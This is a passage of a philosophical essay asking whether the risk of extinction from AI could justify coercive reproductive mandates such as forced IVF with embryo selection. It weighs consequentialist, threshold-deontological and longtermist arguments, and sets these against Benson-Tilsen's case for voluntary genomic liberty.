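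How well the argument holds up at very high stakes depends on the effects of officials' mistakes. Suppose officials who feel sure that coercion is necessary are right only one time in a hundred. If their mistakes harm only the people they coerce, then on Bostrom's figure the break-even harm drops from 50,000 lives per person to 500, and the mandate still passes. But if each mistake also raised the risk of extinction by a fiftieth of the amount that a correct decision lowers it, the 99 mistakes would do almost twice as much damage as the one correct decision did good. A strict rule against coercion would then be best however high the stakes were. Mistakes might have this effect if they discredited efforts to regulate AI or left a repressive government in place.

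Yudkowsky treats his rule as nearly absolute for humans. He refuses to imagine knowing for certain that killing one person would save several others, because he thinks no human is ever in that position. His remark about leaving enough survivors to repopulate the Earth suggests that he is less strict when the alternative is extinction, at least about war.

Rule consequentialists reach a similar position without the theory about evolution. They believe an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results when generally accepted. A rule that let governments control reproduction whenever they expected a catastrophe would also have permitted coercion by the Virginia legislators who feared hereditary feeble-mindedness and the Indian officials who feared famine. A rule that allowed only voluntary measures would have prevented those abuses and still allow subsidies for embryo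 selection.

Most rule consequentialists also accept a rule about preventing disasters, which weakens this position. Without such a rule, their code would forbid telling a lie to save a city. Human extinction clearly counts as a disaster, so a defender of mandates can appeal to the exception. The rule consequentialist then has to show that a mandate is not an effective or necessary way to prevent extinction, which again depends on delay, backlash and the number of volunteers.

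### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another reply is that tiny chances of enormous gains should not determine what we do. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Hayden Wilkinson imagines choosing between two charities. Donating $2,000 to the first will certainly save someone from dying of malaria. The second studies how to run human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and donating the same amount to it has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of creating infinitely many happy lives. Anyone who maximises expected value, and puts no upper limit on the value of additional lives, must fund the research. Wilkinson calls such verdicts fanatical. The verdict is the same for a finite number of lives if the number is large enough.

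Some thinkers have proposed ignoring any probability below a certain threshold. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives three examples. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, a risk sensible people disregard. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers one in two quadrillion.

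None of these thresholds excludes the danger from AI, which the philosopher Toby Ord puts at one in ten over the next century. But a policy's chance of preventing extinction can be tiny even when the danger is not. The table compares the two invented mandates from earlier with a voluntary programme, also invented, that reduces the risk by 0.001 points. The single couple's share is the stronger mandate's effect divided among 50 million couples.

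| Action | Chance of preventing extinction | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate, 0.05 points | 1 in 2,000 | Count | Count | Count |
| Mandate, 0.005 points | 1 in 20,000 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| Voluntary programme, 0.001 points | 1 in 100,000 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| One couple's choice | 1 in 100 billion | Ignore | Ignore | Count |

Buffon's threshold rules out the weaker mandate, but it also rules out the voluntary programme while keeping the stronger mandate, which is the opposite of what advocates need. No threshold can rule out a mandate and keep a voluntary programme that has a smaller effect. Discounting can rule out a mandate and keep the voluntary programme only if volunteers already achieve most of the benefit and a mandate would add very little.

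Counting what many people achieve together would restore the case for voluntary measures, but it would also apply to a mandate, which is collective action too. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, even though firing together would very probably have stopped it. She argues that if a theory of discounting can solve this problem by considering other people's choices, it must also count the combined effect of everyone working against existential risk.

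The results also depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Kosonen observes that the chance of a pandemic ending humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 is tiny, as it is for every other hour. Someone who dismissed the risk in each hour would dismiss the whole risk.

Discounting faces deeper objections. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if the man lets him reduce the probability of getting them by 0.1%. Refusing seems timid, and refusing the next offer on the same terms seems just as timid. After 50,000 trades the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of living, and he dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory must be "reckless" and prefer an arbitrarily tiny chance of a huge gain to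 a sure thing, be "timid" and sometimes refuse an unlimited gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Discounting small probabilities is a timid view, and Beckstead and Thomas object that timid views make our decisions depend on things we can't affect, such as how many people live in distant galaxies. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt and concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. He also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

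*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) offers a more moderate theory, based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that if people are uncertain enough about how much value the world contains regardless of their choice, choosing dominant options leads to most of the sensible results of maximising expected value. But it does not require them to accept an option that is better only because of a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff. The theory would therefore allow a government to decline a mandate whose only appeal was a tiny chance of saving 10^16 lives, though it would also allow the government to impose it.

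Discounting tiny probabilities is more useful against the extreme versions of the charge. On Bostrom's figure, even a few chances in a hundred million of preventing extinction would justify forced sterilisation, but Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore odds that small. But people buy insurance against events less likely than one in 2,000, so anyone who thinks a mandate would lower the risk of extinction by that much needs another reason to oppose it.

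### Uncertainty about morality

Most people are not certain that maximising expected value is the right way to make moral decisions. Even someone who thinks it is probably wrong may have to follow its more extreme conclusions, depending on how they deal with their doubt.

Suppose a woman is 99% confident in a moral theory on which forcing one person through IVF is as bad as ten deaths. She puts her remaining 1% in expected-value reasoning that counts 10^16 future lives, on which the mandate is worth 50,000 lives per person coerced. If she weights each theory's verdict by her confidence in it, the benefit is 500 lives per person coerced and the harm is 9.9 deaths, so she supports the mandate even though she is 99% sure it is wrong.

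This calculation works only if she can measure both theories on the same scale, which many philosophers doubt. Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without that assumption. They suppose that a person applies expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, and never prefers an option that is worse according to every theory she takes seriously. Then if she gives any credence to a reckless theory, her own preferences must be reckless too. They suggest that this result may be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty in this way.

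One alternative they mention is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true, a view known as My Favourite Theory. A woman who is 51% confident that people have a right to refuse medical treatment would then reject mandates, but she could still support subsidies, which don't violate that right. But a woman who is 51% confident in expected-value reasoning would have to ignore her 49% confidence in the right to refuse. So My Favourite Theory protects the distinction between mandates and voluntary measures only for people who already find the distinction more plausible than not.

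Moral uncertainty is a modest reason to try voluntary measures first. Most moral views that accept IVF allow parents to choose an embryo, but very few allow the state to force them to. (Some religious views reject both.) This reason is not enough to rule out a mandate if voluntary measures fail.

### If the facts changed

Consequentialist objections to coercion depend on facts that could change. Imagine that governments have paused AI for fifty years, and that clinics can make eggs and sperm from a skin sample and safely add 30 IQ points to a child. Few parents volunteer, but most voters would accept a mandate. The children would have time to grow up before the pause ended, there would be little backlash, and the gain would be large. A consequentialist would find it very hard to oppose the mandate.

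Many people will also think that the consequentialist gives the wrong explanation even today. If a government forces a woman to undergo IVF, it seems to wrong her because of what it does to her, whether or not the policy also loses votes for AI regulation.

The best consequentialist answer to the first problem is that the improvements needed to make a mandate effective would also make it unnecessary. A safe 30-point gain would appeal to many parents, and it would match a universal three-point gain if the parents of just one child in every 560 used it. If hardly anyone wanted the technology even when it was free, that would suggest widespread fear or distrust, and a government that made it compulsory could expect fierce resistance.

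People can refuse something individually and still vote to make it compulsory for everyone, as they do with taxes. A couple might reason that one more gifted child would hardly affect humanity's chances of survival, so embryo selection isn't worth the trouble unless everyone else does it too. But voters who felt that way could pay volunteers instead. Paying $100,000 per child to the parents of one child in 560 would cost about $23 billion a year worldwide. A mandate would be necessary only if people would refuse even a large payment but tolerate compulsion, which is unlikely.

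A consequentialist could go further and support a constitutional ban on reproductive coercion, because officials who believed they had found a rare justified exception would probably be wrong. The ban would protect parents much more firmly than a fresh calculation for every new danger. But a consequentialist values the ban only for its results, and would have to let a government break it if there were overwhelming evidence that this would prevent extinction. A woman facing forced IVF could still object that the government had no right to do this to her, and a calculation of consequences cannot explain why she might be correct.

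## Whether rights still hold when extinction is at stake

A woman who says the government has no right to force IVF on her is appealing to a side constraint, a moral limit on pursuing the greater good. Whether advocates of embryo selection can agree with her depends partly on how they argued for it.

Two hypothetical people, Nora and Oliver, both support embryo selection because of the risk of extinction. Nora thinks that a couple who choose among their own embryos violate nobody's rights. She sees the risk as a reason to support an already permissible practice, much as a shortage of nurses is a reason to fund nursing schools. Oliver thinks that embryo selection may well violate rights, but that the risk of extinction overrides them. He might believe, for instance, that every embryo has a right to life, so a couple who create five and discard four violate the rights of those four.

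The reductio applies directly to Oliver because he has already said that extinction risk can justify violating a right. He must therefore explain why it overrides the embryo's right but not the woman's. If he thinks discarding an embryo is as bad as killing an adult, he has no good answer, because he has accepted four killings for each birth, and forcing a woman to have surgery is less bad than that. If he thinks the embryo's right is weak, he can say that the woman's is stronger, but then he has to say how much stronger and what would justify overriding it.

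Nora has not conceded this, because her claim that extinction risk is a reason to do permissible things implies nothing about impermissible ones. The charge applies to her only if she also believes that we ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, and in that case her remark about rights added nothing to her argument. Benson-Tilsen mostly argues as Nora does, since he proposes that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes or to decline to. But an advocate can easily slip into arguing like Oliver, for example by answering a worry about discarded embryos with "otherwise everyone will die."

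Nora still needs to decide whether her constraint holds no matter how high the stakes are, or whether high enough stakes would override it.

### Constraints that never give way

An absolute constraint holds whatever the consequences. Someone who believes in an absolute constraint against forced medical treatment rejects the mandate whether 8.2 billion or 10^16 lives are at stake, and doesn't need to estimate anything. But they must also refuse to force one woman through IVF when doing so would certainly save everyone on Earth, including her, and very few people believe that refusal would be right.

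Absolutists also have difficulty with risk. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolutist may allow this if the skier means to kill them, but if he doesn't know they are there, he is innocent. Nobody knows which is true. The absolutist could permit the shot when the chance that the skier is innocent is below some limit, say 5%. But if there is a second skier above another group, and each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, the absolutist may shoot either one, yet the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8%, so shooting both seems to be forbidden.

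This problem matters more for voluntary measures than for mandates. A mandate would certainly coerce people, so an absolutist can reject it without considering probabilities, whereas a subsidy would only risk violating someone's rights. Suppose that clinics, through error or fraud, treat one woman in 1,000 without valid consent. An absolutist who disregards risks below 1% would allow any one woman's treatment but would have to forbid a programme for 5,000 women, because it would have a 99% chance of violating at least one woman's rights.

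*Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses a way of rounding such risks down, which multiplies the weight of the duty against an act by the probability of violating that duty and treats a small enough result as zero. The act is then judged by its ordinary harms and benefits, which is why someone may drive to the supermarket despite the slight risk of killing a pedestrian. This is better than a limit on probability alone, because it treats a small risk of killing a billion people as worse than the same risk of killing one. But it doesn't settle the case of the clinics, because the absolutist still has to decide whether to round the result for each woman, which is tiny, or the result for the whole programme, which amounts to five women treated without consent.

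A simpler answer is that the constraint forbids the government to coerce patients, but not to fund a lawful service in which somebody else might break the rules. If it forbade that too, absolutists would have to close every hospital. On this reading, an absolutist can reject mandates and support subsidies, but can't easily persuade anyone who thinks that saving the whole human race would justify one forced operation.

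### When a threshold gives way

Threshold deontology is the view that side constraints hold until breaking them would avert a large enough harm. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander examines Michael Moore's version in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Moore holds that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough people are in danger. He sets the threshold very high, and thinks that almost no decision a real interrogator faces would meet it.

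The invented mandate coerces 100 million people to lower the probability of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. Suppose the coercion harms each person as much as losing 0.01 of a life, or six months for someone with 50 years left. The total harm is then equivalent to losing a million lives. Suppose also that the constraint can be overridden only when the expected benefit is at least 1,000 times the harm.

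| What counts | Expected lives saved | Benefit to harm | Constraint at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 4.1 million | 4 to 1 | Holds |
| Future people, with a 20% risk every century | 25 million | 25 to 1 | Holds |
| Future people, with a 1% chance of a long, safe future | 50 billion | 50,000 to 1 | Gives way |
| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 5 trillion | 5 million to 1 | Gives way |

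In the first row, someone who maximised expected value would impose the mandate because it does four times as much good as harm, but a threshold deontologist would refuse because of the constraint. The two agree in the last row.

A threshold of 1,000 to 1 is rather lenient. If forced IVF harms a woman as much as losing 0.01 of a life, a government could force her through it to save ten strangers. Many people would not allow that, just as they would not allow the government to take her kidney to save ten strangers. They might require 1,000 lives saved for each woman coerced, a threshold of 100,000 to 1. That would reverse the verdict in the third row but not in the fourth. To block the mandate there too, the threshold would have to exceed 5 million to 1, and a government could not force one woman through IVF even to save a town of 50,000 people. Someone might accept that, but they would be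 close to an absolutist.

So the stopping point depends far more on how future people count than on where the threshold lies. Even if only people now alive count, a threshold of 1,000 to 1 would permit a mandate that lowered the probability of extinction by about 12 percentage points. Today's embryo selection could not come close to that, but a much stronger technology conceivably could during a long pause in AI development.

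Larry Alexander's main complaint about thresholds is that they are arbitrary. As Hurd (2018) summarises it in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, he worries that deontologists add thresholds to escape devastating counterexamples, although nothing in the theory explains them. Hurd thinks whether he is right depends on a more basic question about how to understand deontology. The narrower complaint, that nobody can say why the number should be 1,000 and not 900, seems less serious. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes mature enough to vote either, and the mandate's ratio is either so low or so high that a precise threshold is seldom needed.

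Alexander also noticed that if the people in danger are one short of the number that would justify killing an innocent person, someone could make the killing permissible by putting one more person in danger. Extinction risk makes this problem stranger, because raising the number of expected future lives can be enough to meet the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 to 1, the hypothetical mandate becomes permissible once two trillion lives are at stake. Suppose humanity could expect 1.9 trillion future lives, and a promising plan to settle Mars might raise that to 2.1 trillion. A government would then be permitted to force women on Earth through IVF, even though the plan made no difference to them or to the danger from AI.

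The ratios also depend on counting a small chance of saving everyone as equal to saving a smaller number for certain, which a threshold deontologist can reject. The invented mandate would prevent extinction one time in 2,000. The other 1,999 times, the government would force 100 million people through IVF without changing whether humanity survived. Nora could insist that coercion can override a right only if it is likely to avert the disaster, which would rule out the mandate in every row of the table. But she would then have to explain why a government may quarantine a traveller who has only a 1% chance of carrying a deadly new virus.

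### What Greaves and MacAskill allow

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make the best-known argument that high stakes change what people ought to do. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) first argues that in the most important decisions we face, the best options are those that are best for the far future. That is a claim about value, and someone who believes in rights could accept it and still deny any duty to choose those options. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument:

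1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions facing people today are like that.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

They are discussing how to spend charitable money and which career to choose. They support the first premise mainly by arguing that ignoring the stakes leads to absurd results, such as Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life. They add that in wartime people may lose ordinary freedoms to buy luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious danger.

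The argument does not cover cases where doing the most long-term good would violate a serious side constraint, and Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes. In a footnote, they consider whether their view would justify atrocities for the long-term good, with the guillotine as the example, and say they think it would not. They find something close to absolutism much more plausible for serious constraints, and say that a good expected result is not enough to justify breaking them. They also think that in almost every case where an atrocity would serve the long-term good, some other option would do about as much good without it; France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

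The second reason is quite strong when applied to the mandate. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. If further spending worked equally well, $50 billion would reduce the risk as much as the hypothetical mandate, at a cost of $500 for each person the mandate would coerce. They expect diminishing returns, so the cost would probably be higher, but even several times that sum would be a modest price for leaving 100 million people alone. However, this reason depends on the facts, and it would not protect parents from coercion in a world where every other option had failed.

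The first reason does not depend on the facts in that way, but Greaves and MacAskill state it in only one sentence and don't say which constraints count as serious. A constraint against forced surgery on 100 million people presumably would. They also don't say at what point a near-absolute constraint can be overridden, so neither Oliver nor Nora can use their paper to decide what to do in the last row of the table.

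Greaves and MacAskill use the wartime example to discuss prerogatives, which are permissions to put one's own life and family ahead of the greater good. Critics could argue from it that extinction risk overrides a couple's prerogative to conceive in the ordinary way. If so, the couple ought to choose IVF, but it would not follow that anyone may make them, just as a duty to give a kidney would not entitle anyone to take it. Greaves and MacAskill do say that the far future might turn out to matter most in a much wider range of decisions, including whether to have a child, though they call this far from obvious. That too would be a conclusion about what parents ought to choose.

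The question is harder for governments than for individuals. Greaves and MacAskill cite Thomas Nagel's observation that consequences matter more in public morality than in private morality, and suggest that the higher stakes of public decisions partly explain this. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. A defender of mandates could use both points, but they apply best to powers such as taxation, which override only minor constraints.

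### Whether the claims of future people add up

A defender of rights can also dispute the moral weight of the 10^16. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen does this in *Staking Our Future*, which rejects the stakes-sensitivity argument. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he accepts that a future full of wonderful lives may be the best outcome we can bring about, but denies that we are therefore obliged to bring it about. In one example, a woman named Hiroko can have a mildly happy child or no child. If she has none, nobody is worse off, so the happiness the child would have had doesn't oblige her to have the child.

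The same reasoning applies to people who will exist only if humanity survives. If they never exist, they have no complaint against a woman who refused IVF. That would leave only the 8.2 billion people now alive to weigh against her right, and the ratio would fall from 5 million to 1 back to 4 to 1. Greaves and MacAskill object that this reasoning would also undermine the case for acting on climate change. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any climate policy affects which people are born, yet governments clearly ought to act. This is a good answer for climate change, because many people will exist whatever we do and some policies leave them better off than others. Extinction would leave nobody to be better or worse off, and Greaves and MacAskill themselves say that the value of preventing it may depend on controversial views about population. Most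 people think the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion deaths, but it is much less clear that this difference can override someone's right to refuse surgery.

Emma Curran grants that future people have the same sort of claims as anyone else, but argues that those claims are very weak. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), she starts with a train that will run over an unconscious man unless a bystander stops it, which would make the passengers late. The bystander must stop the train however many passengers there are. Adding up their inconvenience until it outweighs the man's death seems disrespectful to him, and nobody would experience the total.

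Curran then imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, although either everyone in the country dies or nobody does. Each of the 100 million can claim only a one-in-two-million better chance of survival, while each patient faces certain death without treatment. Curran concludes that if tiny claims cannot be added together, Arthur must treat the patients, however large the population is.

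Her argument concerns whom to help, but it extends naturally to coercion. The invented mandate lowers each living person's chance of dying in an extinction by one in 2,000, which is worth 0.0005 of a life. Each woman forced through IVF loses 0.01 of a life, or 20 times as much. If we may only compare one person's claim with another's, the woman's claim is stronger, and adding 10^16 future people to the other side doesn't change that. She loses this protection if the mandate lowers the risk by more than one percentage point, because each living person then gains more than she loses from IVF. That includes the woman herself, since extinction would kill her too.

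Many philosophers prefer a less strict view, on which smaller claims can add up if each is large enough to be relevant to the bigger one. Curran tests relevance by asking whether someone could refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare another person the larger one. A man may not refuse to cross a fairly dangerous road to save a choking child, so his tiny risk of death is irrelevant to the child's claim. But in Curran's cases the person with the stronger claim is dying, and a woman forced through IVF is not. A one-in-2,000 risk of death is equivalent to cycling about 17,500 miles, based on figures from Greaves and MacAskill. Someone could probably refuse to run that risk to spare a stranger a course of IVF. If so, the claims of the living are relevant and add up to four times the harm of the forced IVF, and this view cannot rule out the mandate without a separate constraint against coercion.

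Using Curran's argument to protect parents also weakens the AI-risk case for subsidising embryo selection. On her view, money that could save dying patients should not go to research with a slight chance of preventing a catastrophe. Her argument would not count against legally permitting embryo selection, because permission takes nothing from patients.

In her chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran admits that her argument seems to show that the moral theory behind it is absurd. In one hypothetical case, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million. It seems obvious that a government should protect the city before paying for one patient's expensive treatment, but the theory implies that the patient should come first. She replies that eruptions recur, so a government that guards against many of them can expect to save real people at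 some point, even if no single project is likely to.

In the case of AI, this reply has the odd consequence that Curran's argument restrains people less the more certain they are of doom. Extinction can happen only once, so a government can expect to save people only if catastrophe is more likely than not and its whole programme will probably prevent it. Benson-Tilsen's estimate of around 20% by 2050 doesn't meet that condition. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could say that it is met and then try to include a mandate in the programme. In a working paper, Karri Heikkinen draws a different lesson from the conflict, advising longtermists to argue against views that limit how claims can be added up instead of trying to accommodate those views.

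Charlotte Unruh's chapter *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best* objects to the stakes-sensitivity argument on different grounds. She argues that people ought to help others often enough, but may choose whom to help and how. They have no general duty to bring about the best results, even when doing so would require little sacrifice. If she is right, parents have no duty to produce gifted children for humanity's sake, and a law requiring them to do so could not be defended as enforcing a duty they already had.

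The philosopher Richard Chappell answers her in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*. He imagines someone who can send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person by pressing a button. He says it would be indecent to refuse on the grounds that one's personal cause is music. He also thinks good people ask what is most worth doing and don't stop at the minimum duty requires. Both points seem right, but neither supports a mandate. IVF is far more burdensome than pressing a button, and the law can't reasonably demand that everyone act as an especially good person would. Chappell himself says the stakes-sensitivity principle is modest enough for even an absolutist to accept.

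A footnote to Chappell's post mentions a more radical idea from the philosopher David Wiggins. On his view, the good that an atrocity would do gives us no reason at all to commit it, so a mandate's five trillion expected lives would not count in its favor. This protects parents completely, but it is still a form of absolutism, and it has the same difficulty with the single operation that would save everyone.

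### Stopping AI developers by force

Some people who fear AI support force against those who build it. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for an international ban on large AI training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing illicit data centres if necessary. According to Truthdig, he thought governments should be willing to risk nuclear war. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, also calls for a treaty that governments would back with military strikes as a last resort. A critic can fairly ask why someone who supports such force for humanity's survival would refuse to coerce parents.

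The usual answer is that developers, unlike parents, create the danger. If advocates are right about AI, a company that trains a superhuman system is exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent, and a government that stops the company is defending them. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) discusses the common view that there is stronger reason not to do harm than not to merely allow it. Developers would be doing harm, while a couple who conceive naturally at most fail to prevent it.

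A reproductive mandate also uses people in a way that a ban on AI development does not. It relies on women's bodies to produce the children who are supposed to save everyone, so it treats women as a means to other people's safety. A ban only requires developers to stop, and it would work just as well if they had never existed. This difference doesn't depend on whether anyone is to blame. An engineer who sincerely believes that her system is safe may be innocent, but stopping her still removes a threat without making use of her.

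A critic might reply that parents affect the future too. Every birth changes who meets whom for centuries afterwards, and some of those changes will lead to deaths. Mogensen and MacAskill show in *The Paralysis Argument* that if constraints against doing harm cover such remote and unforeseeable effects, we should all do as little as possible. That conclusion is absurd, so any usable constraint has to treat building a machine that might kill everyone differently from having a baby.

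The distinction between developers and parents is sound, but it doesn't justify everything Yudkowsky would accept. Air strikes also kill cleaners and security guards, and a nuclear war would kill billions of people who had no part in developing AI. Torres cites an estimate that three billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, so about five billion would die. If enforcing a ban carried a 1% risk of such a war, the expected death toll would be about 50 million, which is 50 times the total harm of the hypothetical mandate.

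An advocate can say that these people would die as a side effect, whereas the mandate would use the women it coerced. Many deontologists do think it is worse to harm people as a means than as a foreseen side effect. But suppose the ban lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. Counting only people now alive, it would save 820 million lives in expectation, or about 16 for every life it put at risk through war. That is far below a threshold of 1,000 to 1. The advocate therefore has to set a much lower threshold for endangering bystanders than for forcing a woman through IVF, even though the bystanders might die and the woman almost certainly wouldn't. Someone who supports a ban enforced by inspections, fines and prison sentences for developers doesn't have this problem.

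### Quarantine and conscription

Under quarantine, the government confines someone with a dangerous infection until she no longer threatens other people, even though she is not at fault. If she were not there to infect anyone, it would have no reason to confine her. Quarantine is therefore a model for restricting AI developers, but it does not support mandating embryo selection, because a couple who decline it pose no such danger to their neighbours.

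Conscription is much more awkward. Conscripts have not caused the war, and the state uses their bodies to protect everyone else, at a greater risk of death than IVF involves. Holmes relied on this comparison when he upheld Carrie Buck's sterilisation. Anyone who thinks that Britain was right to conscript soldiers against Nazi Germany can't say that a government must never use innocent people as a means to others' survival. (People who reject conscription altogether can say it, and some do.)

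But an army at war needs soldiers immediately and knows roughly what they can do, whereas a mandate would force women through IVF now because their children might become useful researchers in twenty years. Many countries also allow conscientious objectors to do other work. A mandate with a similar exemption would let any couple who sincerely objected conceive without IVF, and if enough couples did, the mandate would achieve little more than a subsidy would.

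If the danger from AI justifies a draft, it most obviously justifies drafting people who could work on the problem today. Drafting the roughly 165,000 people under 40 with IQs above 160 into alignment research would coerce far fewer people than mandating embryo selection, start two decades sooner, and involve no surgery. Hardly anyone proposes this. Draftees might do poor research, but that worry applies at least as much to children whose births the state had required for this purpose.

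If drafting researchers would be unjustified, forced IVF is even harder to justify by analogy with conscription. Someone who would accept such a draft has to explain why forced IVF is different. They could point out that a draft takes a few years of a person's work, while forced IVF intrudes on a woman's body and makes her the mother of a child selected to serve the state's purpose. That is a good reason to set a higher threshold for forced IVF, but it doesn't show that forced IVF could never be justified. Someone who already accepts conscription for national survival will find it difficult to claim that it couldn't.

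## Keeping the AI-risk motive out of reproductive policy

An advocate of embryo selection could avoid the comparison with conscription by refusing to defend any reproductive law as a contribution to humanity's survival, as Benson-Tilsen proposes. He says openly that he wants more gifted people because he fears AI, but he thinks society should judge reprogenetics by what it does for parents and children. He calls this a "motivational firewall" and combines it with genomic liberty, a proposed right of parents to choose their children's genomes or to leave them alone. Together, the two ideas are the most developed attempt by anyone who makes the AI-risk case to limit it to voluntary measures.

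### The motivational firewall

In the discussion below *New cause area*, a commenter said that a charity working against lead exposure can raise IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen answered that humanity would benefit from having more people of very high intelligence, and that reprogenetics could eventually do more than removing lead. He added that this was only his background motive, and that he wanted a firewall between it and his concrete aims, mainly because people might otherwise use a supposed benefit to humanity to justify pressuring or coercing parents.

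In a later reply he explained the separation. His motive is to reduce extinction risk, and his aim is to develop technology that lets parents have healthier and more capable children, along with legal and professional safeguards. He justifies this to society on the grounds that it would benefit nearly everyone, including people who think the danger from AI is imaginary. He sums up his position as reprogenetics "for its own sake, for the sake of X-risk reduction". He also commits to being honest about his motive and aims, telling the public that raising intelligence is part of the plan, and setting clear limits on what he will do.

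The motive is public. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), an extract from the Mother Jones report, describes his ideal future as one in which some of the gifted children have ended the threat from AI and the technology is cheap and widely available.

The commenter he was answering liked the firewall for a different reason. The commenter wrote that most people don't take extinction from AI seriously, so talking about healthy, happy children would persuade more of them. That would make the firewall a persuasion tactic, which could be dropped once it stopped working. A real firewall has to restrict policy even if the public becomes terrified of AI and would vote for anything that promised safety.

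Requiring the case for reprogenetics to hold with AI risk left out would also restrict how fast the technology arrives. Suppose doctors could offer strong germline engineering now, or could first follow a small group of children for ten years to see whether it is safe. Someone who thought only about the children would wait. Someone who accepted Benson-Tilsen's guess that a ten-year delay adds about a percentage point of existential risk might not, because that would mean 82 million expected deaths among people now alive. Under the requirement, those deaths cannot justify a lower standard of safety, and an advocate who would still start early is letting AI risk influence the policy.

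Keeping the AI-risk motive out of reproductive policy excludes only one reason for a mandate, however. A government could still require embryo selection to spare children from disease. Preventing that mandate takes a rule that limits what governments may do, whatever their reasons.

### Why renouncing coercion is not enough

A simpler safeguard would be to support genetic improvement but rule out force. *[Request]: Use “Epilogenics” instead of “Eugenics” in most circumstances*, a forum post, suggests a new word for non-coercive ways of changing human genetics, because "eugenics" makes people think of the Holocaust and forced sterilisation.

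Benson-Tilsen argues in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* (2026) that this safeguard is too weak. Most eugenicists, he writes, wanted to eliminate disease, reduce the cost of caring for the sick, or create a racial utopia. They did not set out to coerce anyone, but they accepted force because those goals seemed important enough to justify it. Someone who keeps such a goal and promises not to use force still has the reason that led eugenicists to use it. A policy can also be wrong without being coercive. His example is a government that pays only light-skinned people to have children.

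He traces eugenics to a belief that he calls the Eugenical Maxim. In outline, it runs:

1. Some traits are good for a child to be born with, and others are bad.
2. There will be so many children that their traits, added together, are extremely important.
3. So we should use the available tools as much as possible to give children the good traits.

Eugenicists disagreed about which traits were good, who "we" were and which moral rules they could override. But in Benson-Tilsen's view they all assumed that their own group's judgment should apply to everyone.

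His own reason for wanting more gifted children nearly fits the same pattern. High intelligence is the good trait, humanity's survival makes it extremely important, and the natural conclusion is that society should make sure more children have it. He needs the firewall to avoid that conclusion. He also warns that the interests of a large enough group, which may include future people, will seem to outweigh any individual's, as they do in the calculation with 10^16 future lives.

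Benson-Tilsen is willing to call some traits objectively better than others, and he would like children to be healthy, intelligent and kind. But he rejects a collective decision to impose the better traits. He compares this to speech. Some things are better to say than others, and this matters a great deal because people say so much, but it doesn't follow that a Ministry of Truth should enforce the better ones. He thinks officials would be overconfident, that many traits have advantages outsiders miss, and that families reasonably want different things. Some deaf parents, for instance, value the language and community they would share with a deaf child.

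These are good arguments against a state that claims to know what is best for each child, but they are weaker against the AI-risk argument, which doesn't depend on knowing that. A government could admit that a child with an IQ of 120 will probably live as well as one with an IQ of 160, and still want more children at 160 because they might make AI safe. To resist this, Benson-Tilsen also has to claim, as he does, that the benefit of certain genes to society, almost regardless of its size, does not justify making anyone have them. His answer to the charge of coercion rests on that claim, and the word "almost" leaves room for exceptions.

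### Genomic liberty

Benson-Tilsen turns the claim into a legal proposal in *The principle of genomic liberty* (2025). He proposes that parents have a natural right to choose their children's genomes, in whole or in part, without state interference. He admits that he knows almost nothing about law and expects his opinions to change.

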